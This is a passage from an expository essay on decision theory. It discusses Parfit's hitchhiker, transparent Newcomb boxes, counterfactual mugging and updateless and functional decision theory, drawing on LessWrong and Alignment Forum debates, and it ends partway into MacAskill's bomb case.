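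But this describes how the man would treat a different driver. He might keep his word to a driver who is never wrong but cheat one who sometimes picks people up at random. If the perfect driver based her decision on how he would treat the fallible one, she would abandon someone who would have paid her, and so she would not be a perfect predictor.

Some readers would drop the assumption of a perfect driver, since nobody could ever know that a driver was perfect. One commenter on Leong's post calculated that a predictor who is right 99.31% of the time has an even chance of making 100 correct predictions in a row. At 99.99% accuracy, the predictor has an even chance of making nearly 7,000 in a row. Leong replied that perfection is a useful simplification. The Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* describes a case close to perfection, in which the agent is a computer program and the predictor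 has its source code and the input it will receive. Only something like a machine error or a hacker could then make the prediction wrong.

Another repair is to have the driver check only whether it is logically coherent for this man to be in town. If it is, she can count on being paid. But she has to examine something about the man to find out, and it is unclear what fact about a person could make it incoherent for him to be in a certain place. If he resolved not to pay in town, his resolution would be about an impossible situation, and it is hard to see what that commits him to. All contradictions are also logically equivalent, so an agent that responded only to the logical content of its situation would have to respond in the same way to every impossible situation in every problem.

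### Leong's construction

Leong's own solution is to ask what the man would do if he received an input that represents being in town. He develops this solution in four steps.

1. List the sequences of observations that someone in the problem could make. The man sees the desert at the start. Later he has seen either the desert and then the town, or the desert and then more desert. Every sequence also contains the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told him them.
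2. Describe the world that goes with each sequence, but leave out how the man makes decisions. Number these descriptions: 1 for the start, 2 for arriving in town after a forecast that he would pay, and 3 for being left behind.
3. Define a fact-derivation function, *f*, that turns a sequence of observations into the number of a world. "Desert, then town" gives 2. Every hitchhiker has the same *f*.
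4. Give each hitchhiker a decision function, *d*, that turns the number into an act. Given a 2, "always pay" returns "pay" and "never pay" returns "don't pay".

World 2 cannot contain a man who never pays, since in that world an infallible driver has forecast that he will. But the number 2 contradicts nothing, and the function "never pay" returns an answer when it receives one. Leong defines what the non-payer would do in town as that answer:

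*d*(*f*(desert, then town)) = don't pay

We take observations that a paying hitchhiker could really have and compute how a hitchhiker who could not have them would respond. A perfect driver gives a man a lift if and only if this calculation returns "pay". Her forecast concerns an input-level counterfactual, like the auditor's question in the first section about how the bank's program would treat an invented applicant. If several sequences of observations lead to the same world, the description needs more detail, because a man might pay after arriving by day but not after arriving by night.

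The construction also gives meaning to the man's resolution, "I won't pay in town", which now describes what he will do if he ever has certain experiences. His model of the world rules out those experiences, so if he did have them, he could conclude that the model was wrong, perhaps about the driver's accuracy.

Leong summed up his view by saying that asking what an agent would do in an impossible situation is meaningless, but asking what it would do given an impossible input is meaningful. A commenter objected to the word "meaningless", since Leong had just found a way to answer the question. The commenter preferred to remove the agent from the description of the world wherever it occurs, including in the driver's head, then put "pay" or "don't pay" in its place and see what follows. No contradiction can arise, because the description no longer contains an agent whose character conflicts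 with the act.

Leong agreed that this gives the right result, but asked which feature of a real hitchhiker makes the driver refuse him a lift. It can't be anything he does in town, because he never gets there. But every real agent responds in some way to a given input, even if only by crashing or doing nothing. Leong replied similarly to the suggestion of using a logic in which contradictions do not imply everything. Such a logic might describe how some unusual agents reason about impossible situations, but the driver must be able to assess anybody.

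The same commenter made another point, which still holds after this exchange. A hitchhiker who finds himself in town may think that his being there shows it is possible, so his ride is safe whatever he does. But a hitchhiker whom the driver is only imagining would reason the same way. He would be wrong, and his mistake would matter because the driver uses the imagined hitchhiker's conclusion to decide whether to give the ride.

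### The transparent boxes

In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box upon seeing it full. The agent sees that the large box is full and must decide whether to also take the $1,000 in the other box.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people think the agent should take both boxes, even though many of them think the hitchhiker should pay. Yet the two problems have the same structure. In both, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they predict that the agent will then give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the problems differently because of how the stories present them. The story about the boxes makes the extra money prominent, while the hitchhiker's story emphasizes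 the danger of dying. Cheating a rescuer also seems wrong for reasons unrelated to predictors.

There is one difference between the two cases. A man whom the driver leaves in the desert has nothing left to decide, but an agent that finds the large box empty can still take one box or both. It therefore has four possible policies, and their payoffs depend on which of its responses the predictor checks before filling the box. With a perfect predictor, they are:

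| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Payoff if the predictor checks the response to a full box | Payoff if it checks the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor checks how the agent would respond to a full box, an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one, so it loses the million because of a choice it never makes. If the predictor checks the response to an empty box, the best policy is to take only that box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. An agent with this policy would leave $1,000 behind if it saw an empty box, so the predictor fills the box and the agent takes both, for a total of $1,001,000.

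A predictor that is right 99% of the time changes these figures only a little. If it checks the response to a full box, the better of the policies tied in the third column is now to take both boxes when one is empty. That policy averages $990,010 instead of $990,000, because the agent gets $1,000 on the rare occasions when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. If it checks the response to an empty box, the best policy averages $990,990, but one time in a hundred the agent faces an empty box, takes only that box and gets nothing. The bomb case, in a later section, raises the question of whether a good policy can justify an act like that.

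A predictor can check how the agent would respond to one specified input, and every policy gives exactly one answer to that. If the predictor instead forecasts what the agent will in fact do, and fills the box if the answer is "take one", it runs into problems with some agents. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees a full one and one box when it sees an empty one would prove either forecast wrong. For an agent that takes one when the box is full and both when it is empty, either forecast would come true, so the predictor could leave the box empty and still be right. The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Strategies* points out that, in the transparent boxes problem, the predictor can consistently give the agent less money unless the agent commits itself to taking a visibly empty box.

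### Two kinds of predictor

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes straight predictors from counterfactual predictors. A straight predictor forecasts what will happen and does not visibly change the agent's situation in response. The predictor in the ordinary Newcomb's problem is a straight predictor, and letting the agent choose first and then filling the opaque box to match would not change any payoff. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, as the hitchhiker's driver and the predictor with transparent boxes do. In these problems the agent can't simply choose first, because its choice depends on what it sees, and what it sees depends on the forecast.

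The post argues that counterfactual predictors turn a problem of individual choice into a game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People tend to reject very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. A proposer who decides against a greedy offer has predicted a rejection that will now never happen. According to the post, one can always redescribe a counterfactual predictor as a player like this, who responds to the forecast in the way that best serves its own goal. The driver, for example, may simply want to get $1,000 and avoid a wasted journey.

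Game theorists have long argued about whether it is rational to plan to do something that one would have no reason to do when the time came. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than the theft alone. But if Bob expects her to carry it out, he does not steal, and she loses nothing. Standard game theory rules out her plan because it requires every part of a plan to be worth carrying out once the players reach it (a condition called subgame perfection). Alice, like an agent prepared to take an empty box, may never have to act on her plan. The hitchhiker's position is harder because he has to pay $1,000 every time the driver saves him.

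The hitchhiker would do even better if he could convince the driver that he would pay and then not pay. *Pragmatic FDT* notes that a human may not be able to do this. The hitchhiker's best option may be to become genuinely willing to pay, for instance by concentrating on his gratitude.

### When EDT has to divide by zero

An evidential decision theorist who sees that the transparent box is full compares the expected values of taking one box and taking both, each conditional on the box being full. If she is certain that the predictor is perfect and bases its prediction on how she would respond to a full box, she assigns probability zero to the box being full and her taking both. Conditioning on that combination means dividing by zero, as with a program that is certain of its own action, so the expected value of taking both boxes is undefined.

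Yudkowsky and Soares state EDT in a form that ignores acts with zero probability. In that form she takes one box, but only because she has no other act to consider. If she was instead certain from the start that she would take both boxes on seeing a full one, then seeing a full box had zero probability, and she cannot even update her beliefs when she sees it.

The usual remedy is to give the predictor a small chance of error. Suppose she began by thinking it equally likely that she would take one box or both on seeing a full box, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Her initial probability of finding the box full and taking only that box was 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and her initial probability of finding it full and taking both was 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Neither is zero, so both expected values are defined. They are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two, so EDT recommends taking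 both. The expected value of two-boxing is undefined when the predictor is perfect, but EDT recommends two-boxing if there is any chance of error, even one in a billion. A good predictor can work this out, so someone who follows EDT will usually find the large box empty.

She would have preferred not to look. If she wore a blindfold, and the predictor knew she would, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and expect $990,000. With her eyes open she expects $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious defect, because free information should never leave a rational agent worse off on average.

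Even when the predictor is perfect, CDT recommends taking both boxes, because taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one if the contents of the box are held fixed. This comparison requires supposing that a predictor the agent believes to be infallible has made a mistake.

### Choosing a whole map of responses

Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids the division by zero because it does not condition on what the agent sees. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) models the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. If S returned Y on X rather than another output, every program that calls S with input X would receive Y. A program containing a different routine that always gives the same results as S would be affected in the same way. Dai treats the physical world as another program that runs S, perhaps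 in several places. In the hitchhiker's world, S runs once in the driver's head and may run again in town. The agent picks the output whose effects on the whole course of the world program it likes best. A component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" estimates those effects, and how it should work is an open problem.

An agent of this kind never explicitly updates its probabilities. It can ignore any world in which nothing depends on its response to X, because such a world adds the same amount to the value of every output. In ordinary cases, the agent therefore behaves as if it had learned from evidence. In Dai's example, an urn starts with five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, as someone who updated after each draw would do.

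McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, in symbols. Let *f* now stand for a map from every possible input to an output, and let E be a possible history of all the worlds the agent cares about. M(*f*, E) is the probability that E would be the actual history if the agent used the map *f*, and U(E) is how much the agent values that history. The value of a map is

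EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all the histories. The agent finds the map with the highest value before it considers its input, and then looks up what that map prescribes for the input it has received.

Dai's first version ranked the possible outputs for the current input one at a time. This can go wrong when an agent's responses to different inputs have to fit together. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and is 90% sure that it would have said "$10" on tails. Saying "$10" is then worth $9 on average and saying "$20" is worth $2, so it says "$10". If it reasons the same way about tails, it gets $10 every time. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares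 complete maps from inputs to outputs, and chooses "$20 on both" because that map is worth $20.

With the transparent boxes, an agent using UDT 1.1 has to compare the four rows of the table. When it sees the million, the agent takes one box if the predictor checks the response to a full box, and both if the predictor checks the response to an empty box. In the hitchhiker's case, the map under which he pays on arriving in town saves his life.

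After publishing his construction, Leong reread Dai's theory and added a note that the theory already used something very similar. He thought his post was still useful for showing that UDT's maps contain entries for observations that the agent could never consistently make, and that a predictor uses those entries. Dai's program has an output for "I am in town" whether or not a driver would ever take it there.

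### The rule of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's rule resembles CDT more closely. In their notation, P stands for the agent's probabilities, *x* for its observations and G for a graph showing what depends on what. The rule is to choose the act *a* with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

where E( ) means expected value and V is utility. Where CDT intervenes on the act, FDT intervenes on the output of the decision procedure for a particular input, and everything that depends on that output changes with it, including any accurate forecast of it. The theories also treat observations differently. A follower of CDT who sees a full box adds "the box is full" to her beliefs and keeps it there. For a follower of FDT, the observation only settles which output to vary, namely the procedure's response to a full box.

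With a 99% accurate predictor that checks the response to a full box, let *q* be the probability that the agent would take both from an empty one. The possible outputs on seeing a full box then have these values:

- "One box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*
- "Both boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

"One box" is the better output whatever *q* is. Oddly, the calculation has an agent who can see a million dollars in the box give a 99% weight to the box's being empty if her procedure returns "both boxes". This is because she is asking what would be true if the procedure she is running gave that answer, and an agent whose procedure returned "both boxes" would usually be looking at an empty box.

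Someone has to supply the graph for this calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares say the largest open problem for their theory may be how to derive it from observation. The five-and-ten problem, discussed in a later section, shows how hard it is to say what would follow if a program returned a different output.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who finds FDT's advice about the transparent boxes insane, has asked why the theory needs such a strange supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. This is false but not impossible, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They object that the predictor studied her actual function, so she would still have to imagine that function being forecast to do something it does not do. This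 objection depends on the assumption that the predictor studied the same function in both cases. If she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would presumably have studied that agent and made an ordinary, correct forecast.

### Must the alternatives share the actual past?

UDT and FDT both compare alternatives in which the predictor made different forecasts. Leong argues in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* that this doesn't mean choices affect the past, even though the forecast comes before the act. He begins with a student who reasons that, because the universe is deterministic, his exam result is already fixed and he may as well go to the beach. In one sense the result is fixed, but so is whether he studies, which partly determines the result. Described this way, there is only one course of events and nothing to choose between. To speak of a choice, we have to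 construct other courses of events for comparison.

Leong next argues that, since we construct these alternatives, they need not have the same past as the actual course of events. If we change only the act and its consequences, we get a person who was bound to go left until the last moment and then inexplicably goes right. To make the story consistent, we also have to change what led to the act. In Newcomb's problem, that changes what the predictor found when it examined the agent, and so what it put in the box. We work backwards only while building the story, and within the finished story causes still come before their effects.

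With the transparent boxes, it is harder to choose what to change. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, another of Leong's posts, lists three assumptions that cannot all hold for an agent who takes both boxes: the agent sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor expects the agent to take one box, and the predictor is perfect. To compare one-boxing with two-boxing, we have to relax one of them. Leong says people usually relax the first, so that the agent either sees a full box or is simulated seeing one. He thinks this is reasonable but a matter of convention, because no mathematical argument can show that the altered problem is still the same problem.

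A commenter disagreed, and wrote a short program containing an agent and a predictor to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. The predictor runs the agent's code on a simulated full box, gets the answer "both", and leaves the real box empty. Leong accepted the program, but said that the commenter had already interpreted "you see a full box" as "you or a simulation of you sees a full box" in writing it, and this was the step he wanted to justify. Unlike Neal, he doesn't think that the agent should therefore wonder whether it is the simulation. The predictor only has to reproduce whatever determines the agent's decisions, so the simulation need not resemble the agent in any other respect.

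Causal decision theorists construct their alternatives by a stricter rule. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that one should judge an option by what happens in the possible worlds where the agent takes it and every fact that the decision does not causally affect is the same as in the actual world. The decision does not causally affect the contents of a transparent box, so in all the relevant worlds the box is as full as it looks, and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. Similarly, the rescued hitchhiker is already in town in every world he should consider.

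A causal decision theorist can still get out of the desert if he can bind himself to pay before the driver decides. CDT recommends binding in that case, just as it recommends signing the one-boxing contract in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. On this view, whether to bind oneself and whether to pay are separate decisions, and they unsurprisingly have different answers because they are made at different times, when the agent can affect different things. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent who predictably acts as it would have bound itself to act gets the same benefits without foresight or a way to bind itself.

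Leong's argument from consistency is strongest when the predictor is perfect, because the causal theorist's alternative then includes an infallible predictor that has made a mistake. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a story in which it mistakenly fills the box and the agent takes everything contains no contradiction, even if the agent's character and upbringing are adjusted to fit the act. An agent who has seen the full box can keep that observation fixed and still compare two possible futures. To persuade her to leave the $1,000, one would have to show that she should give weight to cases in which the box is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

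## Paying after a lost coin toss (counterfactual mugging)

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and then asks the agent for $100. It tells her that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She knows that the predictor is honest and that its predictions are always right. If she pays, she gets nothing in return, whereas an agent who takes only the full transparent box leaves with a million dollars. Should she pay?

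Vladimir Nesov, who published the case in 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*, ruled out several easy reasons for paying. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not commit to paying beforehand. She will never meet the predictor again, so paying cannot earn her anything later. Nesov also assumed that, if physics has many branching worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them. Otherwise she might pay to benefit a real version of herself who saw heads.

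| Response to tails | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, but paying after the coin lands tails loses $100.

The predictor asks everyone who gets tails to pay, including people who will refuse. A perfect driver would never bring a non-payer to town, but here someone who refuses can face the request without contradiction. Leong's argument that the alternatives must be consistent therefore gives the person asked no reason to pay. Her response to tails affects the payoff on heads only because, when the coin lands heads, the predictor works out what she would have done on tails, which makes it a counterfactual predictor.

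### Before and after the toss

Under CDT, the agent should refuse to pay, because she holds fixed that the coin landed tails, and paying only makes her $100 poorer. She should also refuse under EDT. Paying would be excellent evidence that she would have received $10,000 on heads, but she is already certain that the coin landed tails, so the heads case gets zero weight. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdicts, and adds that CDT seems to recommend paying if the predictor keeps coming back, since paying now could raise the chance of winning $10,000 in a later round.

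Neal's argument about simulations also applies here. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor makes its forecast by simulating a conscious person who believes it landed tails. If the agent thinks she is as likely to be the simulated person as the real one, and she wants the real person to have the money, then paying has an expected value of $4,950 even under CDT.

Both theories give different advice before the toss than after it. Nesov imagines a contract under which the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if she refuses to pay. Anyone who knew about the game in advance would do well to sign it, because she would then pay on tails and would gain $4,950 on average. Without the contract, a follower of either theory hopes before the toss that she will pay on tails, but refuses when tails comes up. She had already allowed for that result, and she wants money as much as before.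 Such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that she makes a plan for everything she might learn and then abandons it when she learns one of those things.

A follower of UDT compares complete maps from inputs to outputs, and in that comparison heads keeps its probability of one half whatever she has seen. The map that has her pay on tails is better by $4,950, so she pays. FDT's formula gives the same result. (A later section describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning whose update rule also keeps the value of unrealised branches.)

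### The case for paying

One of the first commenters on Nesov's post asked readers to imagine the opposite toss. The predictor apologises and says that the coin landed heads, but that it won't hand over the $10,000 because it predicted they would refuse to pay on tails. Anyone told this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, they should want to be that sort of person, which means actually paying when the coin lands tails.

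Another commenter told a more ordinary story. A company selling the last two $100 tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize calls at your house while you are out. Your neighbour buys one for you, it loses, and he asks for his $100. Several readers thought you should pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others answered that you have to go on living next to him and may want him to do the same again. The story also differs from counterfactual mugging because your winnings don't depend on whether he expected you to repay him.

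*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contains an equivalent problem without a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is High. She loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that any hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar on every High card, or 50 cents on average. The better policy is therefore to hide Low cards too. When she draws Low, this costs her 25 cents to reduce her loss in the case where she draws High, even though she knows she is not in that case. Poker players often reason this way. In a discussion under his post *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020), Leong objected that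 in a single game Alice has no real reason to hide a Low card unless she thinks Bob is a powerful predictor.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent's only problem is that she cannot bind herself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way against other cases, one of which involves no predictor. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will lose her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after a finite number.

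Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, answers that this only shows she would be all right in a different situation. Some rules help agents who cannot bind themselves, and Meacham constructs one, cohesive decision theory. It ranks strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face, by the formula

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all possibilities *w*. The term ic(w : s) is the agent's initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows strategy *s*, and iu(w) is the utility she initially assigned to *w*. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Soares and Fallenstein noted that this rule resembles Dai's theory. It does not require her to have made a plan or a commitment, so it applies to Nesov's agent, who never had the chance to make either.

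People who design artificial agents have a further argument for paying. If an agent could rewrite itself before a toss, ordinary expected-utility reasoning would recommend becoming an agent that pays when it loses. One commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* concluded that theories that recommend refusing are a waste of time to study, because an AI would not keep them for long. But this argument covers only future tosses, since an agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by rewriting itself to pay for that toss.

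### The case against

The simplest reason to refuse is that the coin did not land heads. Someone who refuses can agree that her disposition would have cost her $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, and ask why this should matter now. Writers on LessWrong often defended one-boxing with the slogan that rationalists should win, and Nesov himself asked whether paying was an example of winning.

Demski distinguishes two kinds of updateless reasoning. In what he calls all-upside cases, an agent who ignores some of what she knows does better in the situation she is in. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, in which the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. Whether a policy of paying counts as an improvement then depends entirely on the probabilities one starts from.

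Leong draws a related contrast in *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019). In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, an agent doesn't need to have committed in advance. If she takes one box, she discovers that she was, in effect, already committed to taking it, and she gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who refuses to pay discovers that she was not committed to paying, and she keeps her $100.

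Larger stakes make the objection more vivid. One commenter on Nesov's post had the predictor ask for the murder of 15 people instead of $100. Another replied that anyone who seemed to receive such an offer was more likely to have gone insane. That reply is sensible, but it does not settle what to do if the offer is real.

### The same offer on both sides of the coin

Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently found a variant in which the payer actually gets the money. The predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks her for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicted that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

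| On heads | On tails | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay | Refuse | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | Pay | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Leong called this the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, after the game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do badly if both are selfish. Here the other player is the agent as she would have been if the coin had landed the other way. If she treats that player's choice as fixed, refusing saves her $100. A follower of CDT therefore refuses however the coin lands and gets nothing, while a follower of UDT pays and ends up with $9,900 either way.

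People who refuse in the original case often rely on the principle that they should compare only alternatives consistent with what they already know. Leong argues that this principle fails here. An agent who sees heads and considers only what she could do on heads, separately from how she would respond to tails, is certain to get nothing. He concludes that we should evaluate policies instead of acts. Once we do, the symmetry of the coin makes it natural to pay in the original case too.

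A commenter replied that an agent can pay in the new case while caring only about her actual self. She has the same reasons after heads as after tails, so she will very probably respond to both in the same way. By paying, she learns that the predictor has almost certainly forecast payment on the other side, just as a one-boxer learns that the box is full. Suppose that paying raises by *d* the probability that she was forecast to pay on the other side. Paying then gains her $10,000 × *d* on average and costs $100, so EDT recommends it if *d* is more than 0.01. In the original case, she cannot receive any money after tails, whatever her choice is correlated with. She can therefore consistently pay in the new case and refuse in the original.

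Leong accepted that paying in the new case does not commit anyone to paying in the original. He suggested weakening the link between the two responses by asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. This change seems too small to help, because it only raises the correlation that EDT needs on tails from 0.01 to 0.02, and an agent who reasons the same way about both prices will still have a much stronger correlation than that. In 2026 he published a version in which the predictor asks for only $1 and does $1 million of damage if it predicted that the agent would refuse had the coin landed the other way. Refusing looks much more foolish in this version, but the same reply can be made.

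The case refutes the view that an agent should ignore unrealised branches even when they determine her own payoff. It does not show that she should value what happens in those branches for its own sake. Leong saw no obvious position between ignoring them and giving them their full original weight, but another commenter sketched one in which the weight shrinks with each step back along the agent's history. In the original case, an agent should pay the $100 if she gives the unrealised branch, where she receives $10,000, more than 1% of the weight of the real one.

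### From which state of knowledge?

The $4,950 is the average gain for someone who knows the rules of the game but not the result of the toss. Nesov's agent was never in that position, because she learned both at once. To judge her policy, she has to decide which parts of her knowledge to set aside. She pays if she sets aside only the result of the toss, but if she also sets aside the rules, she has to consider every other game that a predictor might have played with her.

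A commenter on Nesov's post described one such game. A second predictor, "No-mega", gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first predictor, and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let *p* be the initial probability of meeting No-mega instead of the first predictor. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

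A strictly updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega once the first predictor has appeared, because it cannot use that observation to change *p*. A better answer, from another commenter, is that a hidden No-mega is much less probable from the start than an offer the agent can see, and that an equally hidden predictor might reward payers, so the two hidden predictors should roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about initial probabilities, which UDT does not supply. *Embedded Agency* accordingly limits the theory to agents whose earlier selves could foresee every possible situation.

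Meacham considers several readings of "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds this arbitrary. They could also be the credences of an ideal person in her situation. He prefers to read them as the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. In another version of his theory, the agent uses her present utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been.

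Some people also ask why she should follow her initial credences when she now has better ones. He replies that if they assume it is reasonable to maximise expected utility by one's current credences, they assume the standard theory he is questioning. He thinks we should instead judge a rule by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This test helps his argument about Eve and her apple, but people disagree about which prescription is correct in counterfactual mugging.

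### When the coin is a digit of pi

Choosing a standpoint is harder if the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. In Leong's 2020 post, the predictor tells the agent that the 10,000th digit of pi is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided it had forecast that she would pay on hearing "even". She could not have worked out the digit herself. But if the digit is even, a world in which it is odd is logically impossible.

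Leong thinks this matters less than it seems to. In a deterministic universe, the coin could not have landed heads either. The agent overlooks the contradiction in the coin case because she lacks information, and in the digit case because she lacks computing power. He admits that two consistent worlds fit what she knows about the coin, while only one fits the mathematics. The forecast is well defined in both cases because, as in his account of the hitchhiker, it concerns her response to an input. He uses this to build a digit-of-pi version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which payers again receive $9,900.

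This explains what the predictor forecasts, but not how much weight the agent should give to "odd". Demski says the agent should be ignorant enough of mathematics to pay, but not so ignorant that she misunderstands the problem and acts randomly. He sees no clear line between these two levels of ignorance, and asks how many facts about prime numbers she should use if the "coin" is whether some large number is prime.

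An agent's decision can change more than once as she takes more mathematical facts into account. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if a certain 100-digit number is composite, and gives $10,000 if it is prime to an agent who would have paid. Paying is the better policy if the number's initial probability of being prime is above 1 in 101. About 1 in 230 numbers of that size are prime, so if she considers only the number's size, she should refuse. If she also uses the fact that it is odd, the probability rises to about 1 in 115, and she should still refuse. If she then checks that it is not divisible by 3, the probability rises to about 1 in 77, and she should pay. If she finishes the calculation and finds that it is composite, she should refuse again.

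A commenter on Demski's post wrote a small program to model the problem. The agent can find only short proofs. The predictor can find proofs long enough to simulate the agent, and proving the value of the "coin" takes a still longer proof. The agent adds up the payoffs it can prove for each of its outputs and picks the output with the highest total. It can prove that paying leads to −$100 on one value of the coin and $10,000 on the other, so it pays, but only because it cannot work out what refusing would lead to. An agent too weak to calculate the coin's value also cannot prove that the value is hard to calculate.

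Demski replied that the agent could guess from experience that the coin is hard. The commenter then suggested that the agent spend a short, fixed time choosing a policy and follow that policy from then on. Demski objected that the agent may choose a terrible policy if it stops thinking too early, but loses the benefit of being updateless if it thinks for too long.

Another proposal is to use the predictor's ignorance instead of the agent's, by asking how the predictor chose this fact. This handles some absurd offers well. If the predictor searches for complicated falsehoods and promises rewards if they are true, the agent shouldn't pay. If the predictor chooses truths and falsehoods equally often, an agent might sensibly pay even after an obvious falsehood, as part of a policy that earns money on average. Still, Demski doubts that an agent should give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in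 a world it always considered incredibly unlikely, just because the predictor considered that world likely.

### Revising the starting point

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that the agent keep a prior standpoint but correct its omissions. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush to commit to policies before thinking of all the relevant possibilities. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what its prior should have been had it known of that possibility from the start, then chooses its policy again. An agent that had never thought of No-mega could therefore revise its policy on hearing of it. The agent still does not update on ordinary evidence, so if it had always allowed for tails, it would still pay after seeing tails.

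A critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The authors replied, in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, that the agent loses no expected value in the relevant sense, because it does what would have been best by the prior it now thinks it should have had. This answers the critic only if the agent can distinguish a flaw in its prior from disappointing evidence. Otherwise it could treat every lost toss as a new insight and never pay.

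The distinction is fairly clear for a coin, but less so for mathematics. Suppose the predictor came back every day and asked for another $100 because of the same digit of pi. An agent that always judged its policy from its original ignorance would keep paying even after it had calculated the digit. One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested stopping on the day the agent would have learned the digit if the predictor had never appeared. According to another comment there, the original proposal also let an agent revise its prior by reflecting on how priors should be set. An agent that calculates the digit then has to decide whether it has improved its prior, in which case it should refuse, or has only received evidence, in which case it should pay.

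## The bomb case: judging the act or judging the policy

In counterfactual mugging, following the best policy costs an unlucky agent $100. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which an unlucky agent dies because she follows the best policy.

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice, and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted she would take Right. Its failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. It left a note explaining that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and will never again face a predicted choice.

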